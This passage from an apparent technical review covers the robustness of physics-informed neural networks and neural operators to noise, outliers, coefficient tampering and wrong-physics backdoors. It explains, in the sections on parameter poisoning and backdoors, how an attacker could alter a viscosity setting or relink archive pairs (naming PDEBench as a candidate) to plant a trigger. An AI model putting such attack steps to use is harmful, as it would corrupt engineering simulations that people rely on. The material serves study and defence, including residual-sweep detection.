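*On the choice of physical constraints in artificial neural networks* (Puri, Onishi and colleagues, 2024) shows this protection by comparing a PINN with an ordinary network of the same design. Puri and colleagues trained both on flow around a Rankine oval, the smooth shape formed by placing a fluid source and sink in a uniform stream. The flow has no friction and no local rotation, so the physics term penalised only divergence and rotation. They added Gaussian noise to the correct velocities at 20% of the interior points and included these in the training data.

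With noise equal to 10% of the velocity's standard deviation, the PINN's relative L2 error rose by 8%, from 0.0016 to 0.0017, while the ordinary network's error doubled. With 20% noise, the PINN's error rose by 96%, to 0.0031, and the ordinary network's by 600%.

This case favours a PINN because the velocities on the boundary determine the flow everywhere else, and the equations contain no physical constant that could be wrong. A PINN trained without any interior data reached an error of 0.0024, so adding interior data with 20% noise made the predictions worse. Other training choices also affected the error more than 10% noise did. With clean data at only 5% of the interior points, the PINN's error was 0.0003, about a fifth of its error with four times as much data. The PINN took nearly nine times as long to train as the ordinary network.

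*Enhanced Vascular Flow Simulations in Aortic Aneurysm via Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar advantage for blood flow in a damaged aorta. A PINN consistently outperformed a purely data-driven network on noisy velocities, though the boundary data in that test were clean.

Results are worse when the network also has to estimate the viscosity. *Examining the robustness of Physics-Informed Neural Networks to noise for Inverse Problems* compared PINNs with a conventional solver paired with an optimiser that adjusts the viscosity until the simulation fits the data. For the two-dimensional Taylor-Green vortex, with noise as large as the peak velocity, the typical velocity error was 0.0013 for the solver and 0.01 for the best PINN-based method. The PINNs also underestimated the viscosity on average at noise levels from 0.05 to 1.

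The training records suggest why. At high noise, a PINN often balanced data and physics well at first, then began to fit the noise while its physics loss grew by several orders of magnitude. The paper's suggested cause is the automatic reweighting of the two losses, under which fitting the noise can lower the total loss more than obeying the equations does. Stopping early would help, but the validation data was also noisy and did not reliably show when to stop. In three dimensions these failures occurred even without noise, although the conventional method also failed outright in about 20% of runs.

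A solver can't compromise between its equations and the data in this way. *Wall Shear Stress Reconstruction from Concentration* (2026) estimated the friction of blood on a coronary artery wall from measurements of a substance carried by the blood. A solver fitted to the data had an error of 2.53% without noise and 3.00% at the highest noise level, while a PINN had an error of about 31% even with clean data.

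### Faulty starting data

A physics term offers much less protection when the errors are in the starting conditions. In *Recipes for when Physics Fails*, Bajaj, McLennan and colleagues (2021) gave PINNs the correct equations but added Gaussian noise to the initial state. The mean squared error for the one-dimensional Burgers' equation rose from 0.0116 to 0.1982 with noise of 0.5 on a wave of height 1. The network fitted the 50 noisy starting values too closely and carried their errors forward in time.

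The governing equations do little to protect a model against wrong initial states in its training data, because each starting state has its own valid solution. A flow that starts in the wrong state and then follows the equations has a residual of zero, so the physics term does not penalize it.

Bajaj and colleagues tried adding more physics constraints. For a Schrödinger equation, which describes a wave, they penalised any change in a quantity that the equation conserves. The network then conserved that quantity better but was no more accurate. For Burgers' equation, they split the domain into parts and required the solution to join smoothly, which cut the error to about 0.084. They conclude that physics-based constraints do not solve the problem, although using three subdomains together with a second form of Burgers' equation reduced the error further, to 0.0329. The same three-part network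 had an error of only 0.00003 on clean data.

Smoothing the starting data before training worked better overall. Bajaj and colleagues used a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve to scattered points and estimates how much of the scatter is noise. This reduced the error for the one-dimensional Burgers' equation to 0.0384, and a version that needed less computation and used only 41 of the 50 points reached 0.0080. In two dimensions, smoothing cut the error from 0.044 to 0.0005, but it also blurred the steep front in the flow, where the largest errors remained. Smoothing would probably leave a smooth but false starting state almost unchanged.

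### Outliers

Broken sensors can produce a few wildly wrong readings instead of even noise. These readings do the most damage under a squared loss, because one off by ten units counts a hundred times as much as one off by one. *naPINN* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested this with 225 simulated sensors, adding irregular noise to all the readings and replacing a random 5–15% of them with outliers. The table gives the relative error for two-dimensional Burgers' equation, where a PINN trained on clean readings had an error of 4%.

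| Method | 5% outliers | 10% outliers | 15% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PINN | 22% | 38% | 55% |
| PINN with absolute instead of squared errors | 19% | 22% | 24% |
| PINN with an outlier-resistant loss | 13% | 16% | 18% |
| naPINN | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The standard PINN failed badly even though it had the correct form of the equation. Kim and Kang's method, naPINN, first trains a standard PINN, then computes the gaps between its predictions and the readings. It learns which gaps are typical and gives little weight to readings with unusual ones. An added penalty keeps it from discarding most of the data. In a test on another equation, where 10% of the readings were outliers, naPINN rejected 2,209 of 2,250 outliers and only 152 of 20,250 valid readings.

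These outliers were fairly easy to recognise, since most lay well outside the ordinary noise and were unrelated to one another. Kim and Kang leave drifting sensors and groups of sensors that fail together to future work. If several neighbouring sensors drifted in the same direction, they could pull the prediction towards their false readings and shrink the gaps that naPINN relies on.

### Errors that satisfy the equations

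An attacker can choose errors that do not cancel. In the least-squares example above, suppose the error has the same shape as the flow, eᵢ = bφ(xᵢ). The estimate becomes

Â = A + b

however many measurements there are. With b = 0.1, the 10,000 measurements that reduced random noise to an error of 0.14% leave this error at the full 10%. If the attacker can alter only 15% of the measurements, chosen at random, the estimate is still about 1.5% too high. The altered readings are off by at most 0.1, no more than the ordinary noise, so a filter for unusual gaps would find little to reject.

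None of these experiments tested a deliberately misleading error. The noise tests by Puri and colleagues and Bajaj and colleagues, and those in both blood-flow papers, the viscosity study and the convolution study, used only random Gaussian noise. Kim and Kang's outliers were also random. Downsampling and coarse solvers produce structured errors, but these were not designed to mislead, and the experiments on them did not include a physics term.

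For the full Navier-Stokes equations, an attacker could use a flow simulated with the wrong viscosity, such as the Taylor-Green vortex in the previous section. The physics term of a PINN with the correct viscosity would only weakly penalize fitting that flow. Fitting the false data exactly gives a physics loss of about 0.0003, while obeying the correct equations gives a data loss of about 0.0086, some 30 times larger. Both losses are averaged over ten time units and measured relative to the mean square of the starting velocity. With equal weights on the two losses, the network would mostly follow the false data. A much heavier weight on the physics loss would make it mostly follow the equations instead, provided that the viscosity in them is right, but an attacker may be able to change that too.

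If the network has to infer the viscosity, the physics term does not protect against the false data. The false flow satisfies the governing equations exactly at the false viscosity, so the data loss and the physics loss can both fall to zero.

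## Physics-informed networks trained on the wrong coefficient

A strong physics term can make a PINN follow the equations instead of false data, but someone still has to enter the viscosity or Reynolds number in those equations. In parameter poisoning, an attacker changes only that number before training. The attacker needs write access to a configuration file or a shared software library, but doesn't need training data or knowledge of machine learning.

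McShannon and Dietrich tested this attack in June 2026 on PINNs trained without measurements. The attacker replaces a coefficient λ with λ(1 + δ), where δ is the fractional change. The defender has the trained network, its training loss and the documented value of the coefficient, but no correct solution for comparison. Because the training program computes the loss with the altered coefficient, a low loss shows only that the network has solved the altered equation.

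### Silent failures

McShannon and Dietrich call the result a silent failure if the training loss is below 0.01 but the predictions differ by more than 5%, in relative L2 terms, from those of a clean network, meaning one trained with the intended coefficient. They looked for such failures in three problems:

- Burgers' equation in one dimension, with a viscosity of 0.01/π, or about 0.003.
- Flow in a square box whose lid slides sideways and sets the fluid turning, at Reynolds numbers of 100 and 400. This lid-driven cavity is a standard test for flow solvers.
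- Convection-diffusion, in which a current carries a patch of some substance along while the patch spreads out at a rate set by a diffusivity of 0.01.

For each setting of the first two problems, they trained three networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. Most of the convection-diffusion results come from a single network. The table gives some of the averages.

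| Problem | Coefficient used in training | Clean loss | Poisoned loss | Difference from clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | Viscosity doubled | 0.011 | 0.0007 | 4.8% |
| Burgers' equation | Viscosity tripled | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 8.0% |
| Cavity, Re 100 | Re 150 | 0.0033 | 0.0089 | 28% |
| Cavity, Re 400 | Re 420 | 0.0088 | 0.0089 | 32% |
| Cavity, Re 400 | Re 800 | 0.0088 | 0.0071 | 71% |
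| Convection-diffusion | Diffusivity doubled | 0.000006 | 0.000021 | 26% |

The results were most striking for the cavity at Re 400, where all five changes that McShannon and Dietrich tried, from 5% to 100%, produced differences of 26–71%, with losses close to or below the clean loss. At Re 100, the poisoned losses were higher than the clean loss, by a factor of up to about four. For Burgers' equation, the difference never exceeded 8%, because the extra viscosity only makes an already simple solution somewhat smoother.

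The threshold of 0.01 is a rough guide at best. McShannon and Dietrich chose it as a round number near the clean cavity loss, and they treat their counts of silent failures as illustrative. They count none for Burgers' equation, although tripling the viscosity gave a loss of 0.0001 and a difference of 8%, which meets their definition. The clean networks for Burgers' equation had an average loss of 0.011, which is above the threshold, and 38% of the 21 clean cavity networks trained at Re 100 also exceeded it.

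They also defined a detection difficulty ratio, R, as the difference from the clean network divided by the training loss. A high R is meant to indicate a large error despite a small loss. With the coefficient doubled, R is about 100 for the cavity at Re 400 and about 12,000 for convection-diffusion. This gap doesn't by itself show that poisoning is more dangerous for convection-diffusion, because the loss depends on how the equation is written. Multiplying every term by 10 leaves the solution unchanged but makes the squared residual 100 times larger, so R falls by a factor of 100.

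For this reason, McShannon and Dietrich advise against using R to compare different equations. They suggest dividing the difference by the ratio of the poisoned loss to the clean loss. On that scale, convection-diffusion has the lowest value, at 0.07, while the cavity has values of 0.17 at Re 100 and 0.88 at Re 400, which reverses the order. This measure is still unreliable for Burgers' equation because the clean loss varies greatly from seed to seed.

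### How much of the difference the coefficient explains

All these differences are measured between two PINNs, not against the true flow. The two networks' outputs can differ because their equations differ or because training went differently, and a single distance can't separate the two causes.

In an October follow-up, *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, McShannon and Dietrich (2026) compared the differences between the networks' predictions with those between the exact solutions for two of the problems. Tripling the coefficient changes the exact solution of Burgers' equation by 7.3% and the networks' predictions by 8.0%. For convection-diffusion, the figures are about 35% and 40%. When the coefficient changes this much, most of the difference between the networks' predictions comes from that change.

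The cavity has no exact solution, and its results are erratic. McShannon and Dietrich trained one network at each of several Reynolds numbers and compared each with a clean network at Re 100. The next table shows the results.

| Re used in training | Training loss | Difference from clean network |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0039 | 13% |
| 75 | 0.0039 | 27% |
| 90 | 0.0032 | 62.5% |
| 100 (clean) | 0.0033 | – |
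| 105 | 0.0107 | 8.5% |
| 110 | 0.0086 | 9% |
| 120 | 0.0069 | 25% |
| 150 | 0.0038 | 43% |
| 200 | 0.0111 | 56% |

Lowering the Reynolds number (Re) by 10% gave a difference of 62.5%, while raising it by 10% gave 9% and halving it gave only 13%. In a separate search for the worst case, a network trained at Re 40 differed by 128%, which is worse than predicting no flow. The real flow changes too gradually over this range for a 10% change in Re to account for the 62.5% difference. In the benchmark solutions that Ghia and colleagues published in 1982, raising Re from 100 to 400 changes the horizontal velocity along the cavity's vertical centreline by about 40%.

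McShannon and Dietrich attribute the asymmetry to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth patterns more easily than fine ones. That could explain why a network fits the smoother flow at Re 90 with a low loss, but not why the result is so far from the flow at Re 100. They also suggest that small changes at Re 400 land near bifurcation points, where a flow can switch from one solution to another. This seems unlikely, because the two-dimensional flow first becomes unstable at a Reynolds number of about 8,000, according to *Stability analysis of the steady solution for incompressible lid-driven cavity flow* (Lomasov and Vabishchevich, 2026). Disturbances in the third dimension can grow at Reynolds numbers below 1,000, but these networks model only two-dimensional flow.

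Unstable training is a better explanation, since other groups have had trouble with similar networks. In *Learning in Sinusoidal Spaces with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Wong, Ooi and colleagues (2021) trained several designs on the cavity at Re 400, with 20 runs of each. The standard design with the activation function and weight initialization used in most of the poisoning experiments got stuck in bad solutions. In *NeuralFlowNet* (2026), ordinary PINNs got the flow pattern wrong even at Re 100. The networks in *Hybrid Quantum-Classical PINNs for Scientific Computing* (2026) matched the published benchmark at both Re 100 and Re 400, so these failures are not a limit of PINNs in general. Training problems also occur outside cavity flow. *Improved Training of Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Model Ensembles* (2022) shows two networks of the same design settling on different wrong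 solutions of a simple convection equation because they started from different seeds.

Including pressure may also inflate the figures. Only differences in pressure affect an incompressible flow, and nothing in the cavity training fixes the overall pressure level, so two networks can predict identical velocities but pressures that differ by any constant. McShannon and Dietrich left pressure out of one of their comparisons for this reason, but they do not say whether they left it out of the main results.

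Measuring the distance between clean networks that differ only in their seeds would settle the matter. If it is as large as the distance between poisoned and clean networks, the comparison shows nothing about poisoning. The June paper did not report this distance, but one of its results suggests that it might be large. Three networks trained on the same wrong coefficient had a spread of 0.470, compared with a difference of 0.175 from the clean network.

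In October, McShannon and Dietrich trained seven clean networks on Burgers' equation and seven misspecified ones with the viscosity raised by 50%. After 20,000 steps with Adam, a common training method, two clean networks differed by 6.7% on average, while a misspecified and a clean one differed by only 5.4%. They then continued with L-BFGS, a more precise method often used to finish training. The average difference fell to 1.8% between clean networks and 2.7% between misspecified and clean ones, and the two ranges still overlapped. At a 50% error, someone comparing a suspect network with a single clean one could easily mistake a difference between random seeds for poisoning, or miss the poisoning.

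In the follow-up, clean cavity networks differed from one another by 18% on average and by 28% at most, while misspecified networks differed from clean ones by 133% on average and by at least 91%, so random seeds alone do not explain the cavity result. But 133% is far more than a 50% change in Re should change the flow, and in another part of the follow-up, networks trained at Re 600 and Re 400 differed by only 28%. Perhaps the wrong coefficient sometimes leads training to a different bad solution. The experiments show that changing the coefficient alters a cavity network's predictions, but figures such as 71% are not good estimates of how wrong the flow would be if the networks were well trained.

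### Why the poisoned loss can be lower

The finding that a poisoned cavity network can have a lower loss than a clean one depends on when training stops. The June paper describes training with Adam followed by L-BFGS, but the follow-up lists the same losses as measured at the end of the Adam stage. McShannon and Dietrich then tracked networks trained at Re 400 and at Re 600 through both stages. After 25,000 Adam steps, the misspecified network had the lower loss, at 0.0063 compared with 0.0075 for the clean one. After L-BFGS, the clean network had the lower loss, at 0.00025 compared with 0.00058.

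Part of the early advantage comes from scaling. The coefficient multiplies the viscous term in the momentum equation, and raising Re from 400 to 600 reduces the coefficient to two thirds of its value. If errors in that term dominate, the squared residual falls to as little as 4/9 of its former size even though the network is no better, so losses computed with different coefficients are not comparable.

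A defender who trained a clean copy for just as long would see that the misspecified network no longer has the lower loss, and that its final loss is more than twice the clean network's. A defender with only the misspecified network would see a loss of 0.00058, well below 0.01, and would still have no reason to suspect a failure.

A low residual can also be misleading when every coefficient is correct. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, compared 64 pairs of networks on two other equations. One network in each pair satisfied a required relation between its outputs by construction, and the other was only lightly penalized for violating it. In 83% of the pairs, the second network had the lower residual but broke the relation by more than the permitted amount, so selecting by residual would have favored the worse model.

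### Six unreliable checks

McShannon and Dietrich tried six ways to detect a poisoned network, mostly on the cavity. None worked in every case.

Two of the checks need a clean network for comparison. The first puts the network's output into the equation with the intended coefficient. At Re 100, this gave a residual of 0.0112 for the poisoned network, 3.3 times the clean network's 0.0034. Without the clean figure, a defender can't tell whether 0.0112 is high, and the signal weakens at higher Reynolds numbers, where results vary more between training runs. The second check compares training losses directly. At Re 100, the poisoned loss was 2.7 times the clean one, but at Re 400 it could be lower. Across five network designs, the poisoned loss ranged from 1.03 times the clean loss for the smallest network to twice the clean loss for the largest.

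Two other checks use ensembles, or groups of networks. One trains three networks with the same poisoned configuration, which can't expose the error because all three share it and any disagreement comes from their seeds. The better check trains a group at coefficients 2%, 5% and 10% above and below the documented value, then tests whether the suspect network stands out. It did not stand out in tests at Re 100, 150 and 800, where its distance from the group was only 0.81, 0.44 and 0.57 times the group's internal disagreement. This check might work better with a training method that gives consistent results, since the variation between runs hid the poisoned network.

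The fifth check freezes the trained network and uses gradient descent to look for the coefficient that best fits its output. The answer stayed close to whatever starting value McShannon and Dietrich chose, probably because the gradient was too small to move it far. If the search adjusted Re directly, the slope of the residual would be 1/Re² times the slope with respect to viscosity, or one ten-thousandth as steep at Re 100. McShannon and Dietrich thought that the network's weights were absorbing the signal, but frozen weights can't change. The next method shows that looking for the best-fitting coefficient was the right goal.

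The sixth measures divergence, which was higher in the poisoned networks at some Reynolds numbers and lower at others, as described in the section on Turbulent Flow Net. That result is based on one network at each Reynolds number.

### Finding the coefficient from the residual

The method that worked also keeps the trained network frozen, and it needs no outside data. McShannon and Dietrich computed the network's residual with 31 values of the coefficient and looked for the value that made it smallest.

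It works because the coefficient enters the equation in a simple way. For steady flow in the cavity, the momentum residual is

R = A − νB, with A = (u·∇)u + ∇p and B = ∇²u

where ν = 1/Re. Once the network is frozen, A and B are fixed lists of numbers, one entry for each velocity component at each test point. Writing ⟨·⟩ for an average over those entries, the mean squared residual is

J(ν) = ⟨A²⟩ − 2ν⟨AB⟩ + ν²⟨B²⟩

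This is a parabola in ν that opens upwards. Setting its derivative to zero gives the single minimum

ν̂ = ⟨AB⟩ / ⟨B²⟩

If the attacker set the coefficient to ν′ and the network satisfies the resulting equation exactly, then A = ν′B at every point and ν̂ = ν′. The minimum is therefore at the coefficient used in training, even if the documentation lists a different one. For the Taylor-Green vortex in the earlier section, the same formula gives exactly the viscosity of the altered simulation.

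The parabola also explains why the sweep works better than the first of the six checks. It can be written as

J(ν) = J(ν̂) + ⟨B²⟩(ν − ν̂)²

The first check measures the height of this curve at the documented coefficient. That height depends on how well the network trained and on the size of B. The sweep searches for the curve's lowest point, so it does not need a clean network for comparison.

For three clean cavity networks, the sweep gave Reynolds numbers of 100 to 105. For three networks trained at Re 150 but documented as Re 100, it gave 145 to 155. McShannon and Dietrich suggest flagging any network whose minimum is more than 25% from the documented value. This threshold classifies all six networks correctly, but it would pass a network trained at Re 120 and documented as Re 100. The sweep also recovered a doubled viscosity in Burgers' equation and a tripled diffusivity in convection-diffusion.

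The October follow-up replaces the 31 trial values with the formula for ν̂, and evaluating it takes about as much computation as evaluating the loss once. On the cavity, the formula gave 99 to 103 for clean networks and 149 to 152 for misspecified ones.

### How precise the estimate is

A real network never satisfies its equation exactly. If r = A − ν′B is what remains at the coefficient used in training, the estimate becomes

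ν̂ = ν′ + ⟨rB⟩ / ⟨B²⟩

so the leftover residual shifts the estimate only to the extent that it resembles the viscous term. McShannon and Dietrich express this with a normalised residual, ρ = ⟨(A − ν̂B)²⟩ / ⟨A²⟩, which measures how badly the network fails its own equation at the best coefficient. When ρ is small, the relative error in the estimate is approximately

√ρ |cot θ|

where θ is the angle between r and B, treated as long vectors. At right angles, the leftover residual causes no error at all.

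The cavity illustrates both factors. Its lid moves while the side walls stay still, so the velocity jumps at the two upper corners, which a smooth network can't reproduce. In the follow-up, ρ was about 0.005 with this standard lid, and the estimate was off by 11.9%. Increasing L-BFGS training from 50,000 to 300,000 iterations did not lower ρ. Slowing the lid gradually to zero near the corners reduced ρ to about 0.0006 and the error to 0.085%. That error is far below √0.0006, or about 2.4%, so the remaining residual must also have been almost at right angles to the viscous term. Even then, networks trained at Re 400 and Re 600 gave estimates from 413 to 738 when the test included points right up to the walls, so McShannon and Dietrich left out a strip along each wall.

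To turn the estimate into a test, they needed to know how far ν̂ might be from the documented coefficient for an unpoisoned network. They divided the test points into 64 tiles by position, drew 64 tiles at random with repeats allowed, and recomputed ν̂. The spread over 400 draws gives a standard error, and the test flags a network if its estimate is more than 2.576 standard errors from the documented coefficient. If the errors are purely random, the test should flag about 1% of unpoisoned networks. The table shows the results for Burgers' equation.

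| Error in the viscosity | Flagged after Adam | Flagged after L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 300 | 0 of 30 |
| 0.5% | Not tested | 1 of 6 |
| 1% | 9 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| 1.5% | Not tested | 6 of 6 |
| 2% | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

A 2% error in the coefficient changes the solution of Burgers' equation by much less than clean networks differ from one another, so comparing predictions could not have revealed it. The 2% figure must be recalibrated for other equations. A few clean networks still gave poor estimates of the coefficient. The worst of the 300 was off by 3.93%, and the largest errors came from the networks with the highest ρ. A defender can compute ρ from the network and treat the estimate with more caution when ρ is high.

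### What the sweep can miss

A network that passes the sweep can still be inaccurate, because the sweep identifies which equation the network solved but not how accurately it solved it. In the follow-up, clean cavity networks at Re 400 had errors of 10–26% in horizontal velocity and 20–63% in vertical velocity, compared with the benchmark of Ghia and colleagues. The misspecified networks' errors were only 1.0 to 1.8 times as large, so in some groups even trusted reference data barely distinguished them from the clean networks, while the estimated coefficient separated the two completely.

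A low residual at the training points also does not guarantee a correct flow elsewhere. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, attribute some well-known PINN failures to overfitting. *Regional accuracy of physics-informed neural networks in deep lid-driven cavities* (2026) describes networks that fitted their training points but predicted the wrong flow between them. A defender should run the sweep on points that were not used in training.

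The sweep also tests only the coefficients that someone thinks to check. McShannon and Dietrich list boundary conditions and the shape of the domain as other possible targets, but they altered only coefficients in the equation. If an attacker made the cavity's lid move 10% too fast, the resulting flow would still satisfy the momentum equation at the correct viscosity, so the sweep would find nothing wrong. The defender would have to compare the velocity at the lid with the specification, which is easy for a box but harder for measured inflow in a pipe or an artery.

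The formula for ν̂ requires the coefficient to appear linearly in the residual, as viscosity does, and it extends to several such coefficients at once. In 15 convection-diffusion runs, McShannon and Dietrich recovered the speed of the current and the diffusivity together, with average errors of 0.03% and 0.08%. The method is less reliable when a coefficient also shapes the network itself. They tested this on a one-dimensional equation that mathematicians use to study how fluid equations might break down, where a rate appears in both the equation and the network's design. When only the equation had the wrong rate, the estimate showed about 45% of the change. When both had the same wrong rate, the network's design matched the equation, and for errors of up to 2% the residual looked like that of a clean network.

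A fitted coefficient is harder to interpret if the equation has the wrong form. In *Wrong Operator or Blind Design?*, Fock (2026) fitted a heat equation with a single diffusion rate to data that combined several rates. The prediction error was only 1.36 times the measurement noise, but the fitted rate was 30% off and changed by 27% depending on which part of the time period Fock used. For a PINN trained partly on measurements, an unexpected coefficient could therefore result from a missing term in the equation rather than tampering. Checking whether the estimate varies between time periods or regions could help a defender distinguish the two.

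### Honest mistakes and altered records

McShannon and Dietrich stress that none of their results requires an attacker. A mistyped value, a confusion of units or an outdated configuration file would produce the same network as deliberate tampering, so no one could tell from the network which had happened. They use the word "poisoning" to connect their work with security research, but regard the experiments as closer to a study of how sensitive PINNs are to their coefficients. The follow-up calls the same problem "misspecification".

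This makes the sweep worth running for an engineer even if sabotage seems unlikely. It also means that methods for handling imperfect equations may help against tampering. For example, *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) trains a network to use observations to correct for errors in the equations. This substantially reduced the errors in several tests, including cavity flow. The method requires observations that the attacker has not altered.

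The sweep, like the momentum check on the Taylor-Green vortex, can expose a change only if the attacker has not also altered the record of the intended coefficient.

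## Backdoors that switch a neural operator to the wrong viscosity

A PINN trained on the wrong coefficient solves the wrong equation every time, so a defender can recover the coefficient from its output. A backdoored model gives wrong predictions only on certain inputs. In August 2026, Liu and Liang described neural operators that predict a flow at the correct viscosity for ordinary inputs but at a much higher viscosity when the input contains a small bump. They call this a wrong-physics backdoor because the wrong prediction is a valid solution of the equations for a different fluid.

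### Relinking an archive

Research groups often run a solver from the same starting flows at several viscosities, so the resulting archive holds one correct output per viscosity for each starting flow. Files from the same starting flow usually share a sample number. To train a surrogate for one viscosity, a laboratory pairs each starting flow with its output at that viscosity.

An attacker with access to the archive can change some of these pairs. Let z be a starting flow, T(z) the same flow with the bump added, and G(z) the solver's output. The attacker replaces

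(z, G_correct(z)) with (T(z), G_wrong(z))

for a chosen fraction of the training examples. Both outputs were already in the archive, so the attacker doesn't have to run a solver. Liu and Liang assume that the attacker can edit the stored arrays or the index that links them, and can read the sample numbers, but has no control over the training program. As with any backdoor, someone also has to add the bump to an input later.

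One candidate archive for this attack is PDEBench, a public collection of simulations for training and comparing surrogates (Takamoto, Praditia and colleagues, 2022). It includes simulations of Burgers' equation and compressible flow at several viscosities. For example, one set of two-dimensional compressible flows has versions with viscosities of 0.00000001, 0.01 and 0.1. The incompressible flows all have a viscosity of 0.01, so an attacker has no other viscosity to relink them to. The attack also requires the same starting flows at each viscosity, which an attacker could check by comparing the first snapshots.

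Liu and Liang generated their own data rather than altering PDEBench. Shared archives can contain errors even without an attacker. According to its catalogue entry, the current version of *PDEBench Datasets* includes debugged solutions for Burgers' equation and advection, so an earlier version presumably contained faulty ones.

### Why the network can learn the switch

The altered examples follow a consistent rule. If b is 1 when the bump is present and 0 when it is absent, the training data as a whole describe the function

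H(z, b) = (1 − b) G_correct(z) + b G_wrong(z)

Each combination of starting flow and bump has exactly one answer, and similar starting flows have similar answers, so a network can learn the rule from some examples and apply it to new flows. If the attacker instead paired marked inputs with randomly chosen outputs, the starting flow would not help the network predict the answer, and it could do no better than predict the average of those outputs.

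Advection-diffusion, another name for convection-diffusion, shows how simple the second half of the rule can be. A wave with n cycles across the domain shrinks by the factor

exp(−ν(2πn)²t)

where ν is the diffusivity, which plays the part of viscosity here. Liu and Liang's simulations ran for 0.05 time units, with a correct diffusivity of 0.02 and a false one of 0.8 in their main test. The longest wave keeps 96% of its height at the correct value and 21% at the false one. The next longest keeps 85% at the correct value but only 0.2% at the false one. When the bump is present, then, the network only has to return a faint copy of the longest wave and discard almost everything else.

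Liu and Liang do not claim that a trained network stores the rule in this form. They hypothesize that an FNO may learn it easily because its Fourier layers let a bump in one place affect the whole field.

### Measuring success

For each test flow, Liu and Liang add the bump, run the network to get a prediction f, and calculate two errors:

e_wrong = ‖f − G_wrong(z)‖ / s

e_correct = ‖f − G_correct(z)‖ / s

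Here s is the size of the larger of the two solver outputs. Dividing both errors by s keeps a weak flow from looking artificially far away. The backdoor success rate is the share of marked test inputs for which e_wrong is smaller than e_correct. The margin is e_correct − e_wrong, averaged over the test set.

The success rate alone is a lenient measure because a prediction just past the halfway point between the two flows counts as a full success, even if it resembles neither. Liu and Liang therefore call an attack successful only if the prediction is also close to the wrong flow, the margin is positive and the clean error stays low. They set no fixed thresholds for these criteria.

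### The main results

The study covers 476 campaigns, each with a different combination of equation, network, pair of viscosities, fraction of altered data and size of bump. Liu and Liang ran each campaign with three random seeds, for 1,428 training runs. The full attack accounts for 300 campaigns, and the other 176 are controls. They used two computers and ran 59 of the campaigns on both. Success rates differed between the two by 0.5 percentage points on average and by 4 points at most.

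The campaigns are divided equally among Burgers' equation, advection-diffusion, the two-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations and the Poisson equation. The one-dimensional problems use 64 grid points, 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples. The Navier-Stokes problem uses a 24-by-24 grid and only 128 training and 32 test examples. Its networks predict vorticity, the local rotation of the fluid. The table shows the main results for the three time-dependent problems.

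| Problem and network | Change in viscosity or diffusivity | Data altered | Clean error | Success rate | Error from wrong flow | Error from correct flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, FNO | 0.01 to 0.4 | 40% | 0.007 | 100% | 0.008 | 0.759 |
| Burgers, DeepONet | 0.01 to 0.4 | 50% | 0.222 | 100% | 0.031 | 0.763 |
| Advection-diffusion, FNO | 0.02 to 0.8 | 40% | 0.003 | 100% | 0.006 | 0.876 |
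| Advection-diffusion, DeepONet | 0.02 to 0.8 | 50% | 0.084 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.870 |
| Navier-Stokes, FNO | 0.001 to 0.2 | 30% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.037 | 0.262 |
| Navier-Stokes, DeepONet | 0.001 to 0.15 | 50% | 0.050 | 86.5% | 0.181 | 0.281 |

The FNO results are the most worrying. On the Navier-Stokes problem, the network's prediction for every marked test input was closer to the wrong flow than to the correct one, and these predictions differed from the wrong flow by less than 4% on average. The network's error on clean inputs was 0.019, compared with 0.015 for a network trained on marked inputs with correct answers. A laboratory would be unlikely to notice that difference, especially without an untampered network for comparison. For Burgers' equation, these errors were almost the same, at 0.0066 and 0.0060.

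The attack was less convincing on DeepONet. On Burgers' equation the model switched every time, but its error on clean inputs was 22%, so a laboratory would probably reject it. Liu and Liang present this result as evidence that the switch can be learned, and do not claim that it would go unnoticed. On Navier-Stokes, DeepONet switched for 83 of 96 marked inputs (32 flows, each with three seeds). Its predictions were 18% away from the wrong flow and 28% away from the correct one, so they often fell between the two.

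The two Navier-Stokes rows don't compare the networks fairly, because Liu and Liang used a different false viscosity and a different number of simulated time steps for each one. They also chose the training settings separately for each problem and network, and they warn against using the results to rank designs.

They also ran smaller tests on a Transformer, the design behind most language models, and on two recurrent networks, the GRU and LSTM, which read the grid points as a sequence. On Navier-Stokes, the attack's success rate was 100% for the Transformer, 94% for the GRU and 83% for the LSTM. The lowest rate in these tests was 66.5%, for the LSTM on Burgers' equation. Results could also vary widely between training runs. The GRU averaged 83% on advection-diffusion, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across three seeds. The backdoor therefore also works in networks other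 than neural operators, although less reliably in some designs.

For the Poisson equation, the FNO and DeepONet both switched to the false answers for more than 99% of marked inputs. Liu and Liang put this case in an appendix and make a narrower claim about it, based only on how close the predictions came to the false answers, because the size of a Poisson residual depends strongly on the coefficient.

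### What the controls rule out

Each control removes one part of the attack. The next table gives the FNO's results, with the same false viscosities, altered fractions and bumps as the main results.

| Problem | Altered training examples | Clean error | Success rate | Error from wrong flow | Error from correct flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | Bump and matching wrong output | 0.007 | 100% | 0.008 | 0.759 |
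| Burgers | Bump only | 0.006 | 0% | 0.757 | 0.010 |
| Burgers | Wrong output only | 0.244 | 0.3% | 0.546 | 0.286 |
| Burgers | Bump and shuffled wrong output | 0.038 | 100% | 0.359 | 1.023 |
| Burgers | Shuffled wrong output only | 0.339 | 31% | 0.473 | 0.369 |
| Navier-Stokes | Bump and matching wrong output | 0.019 | 100% | 0.037 | 0.262 |
| Navier-Stokes | Bump only | 0.015 | 0% | 0.341 | 0.028 |
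| Navier-Stokes | Wrong output only | 0.173 | 0% | 0.914 | 0.708 |
| Navier-Stokes | Bump and shuffled wrong output | 0.304 | 96% | 0.492 | 0.552 |
| Navier-Stokes | Shuffled wrong output only | 0.543 | 52% | 0.690 | 0.670 |

In the bump-only control, the attacker adds the bump to the input but leaves the correct output in place. The network learns to ignore the bump, and its predictions stay close to the correct flow. This shows that the bump alone does not push a network towards a higher viscosity.

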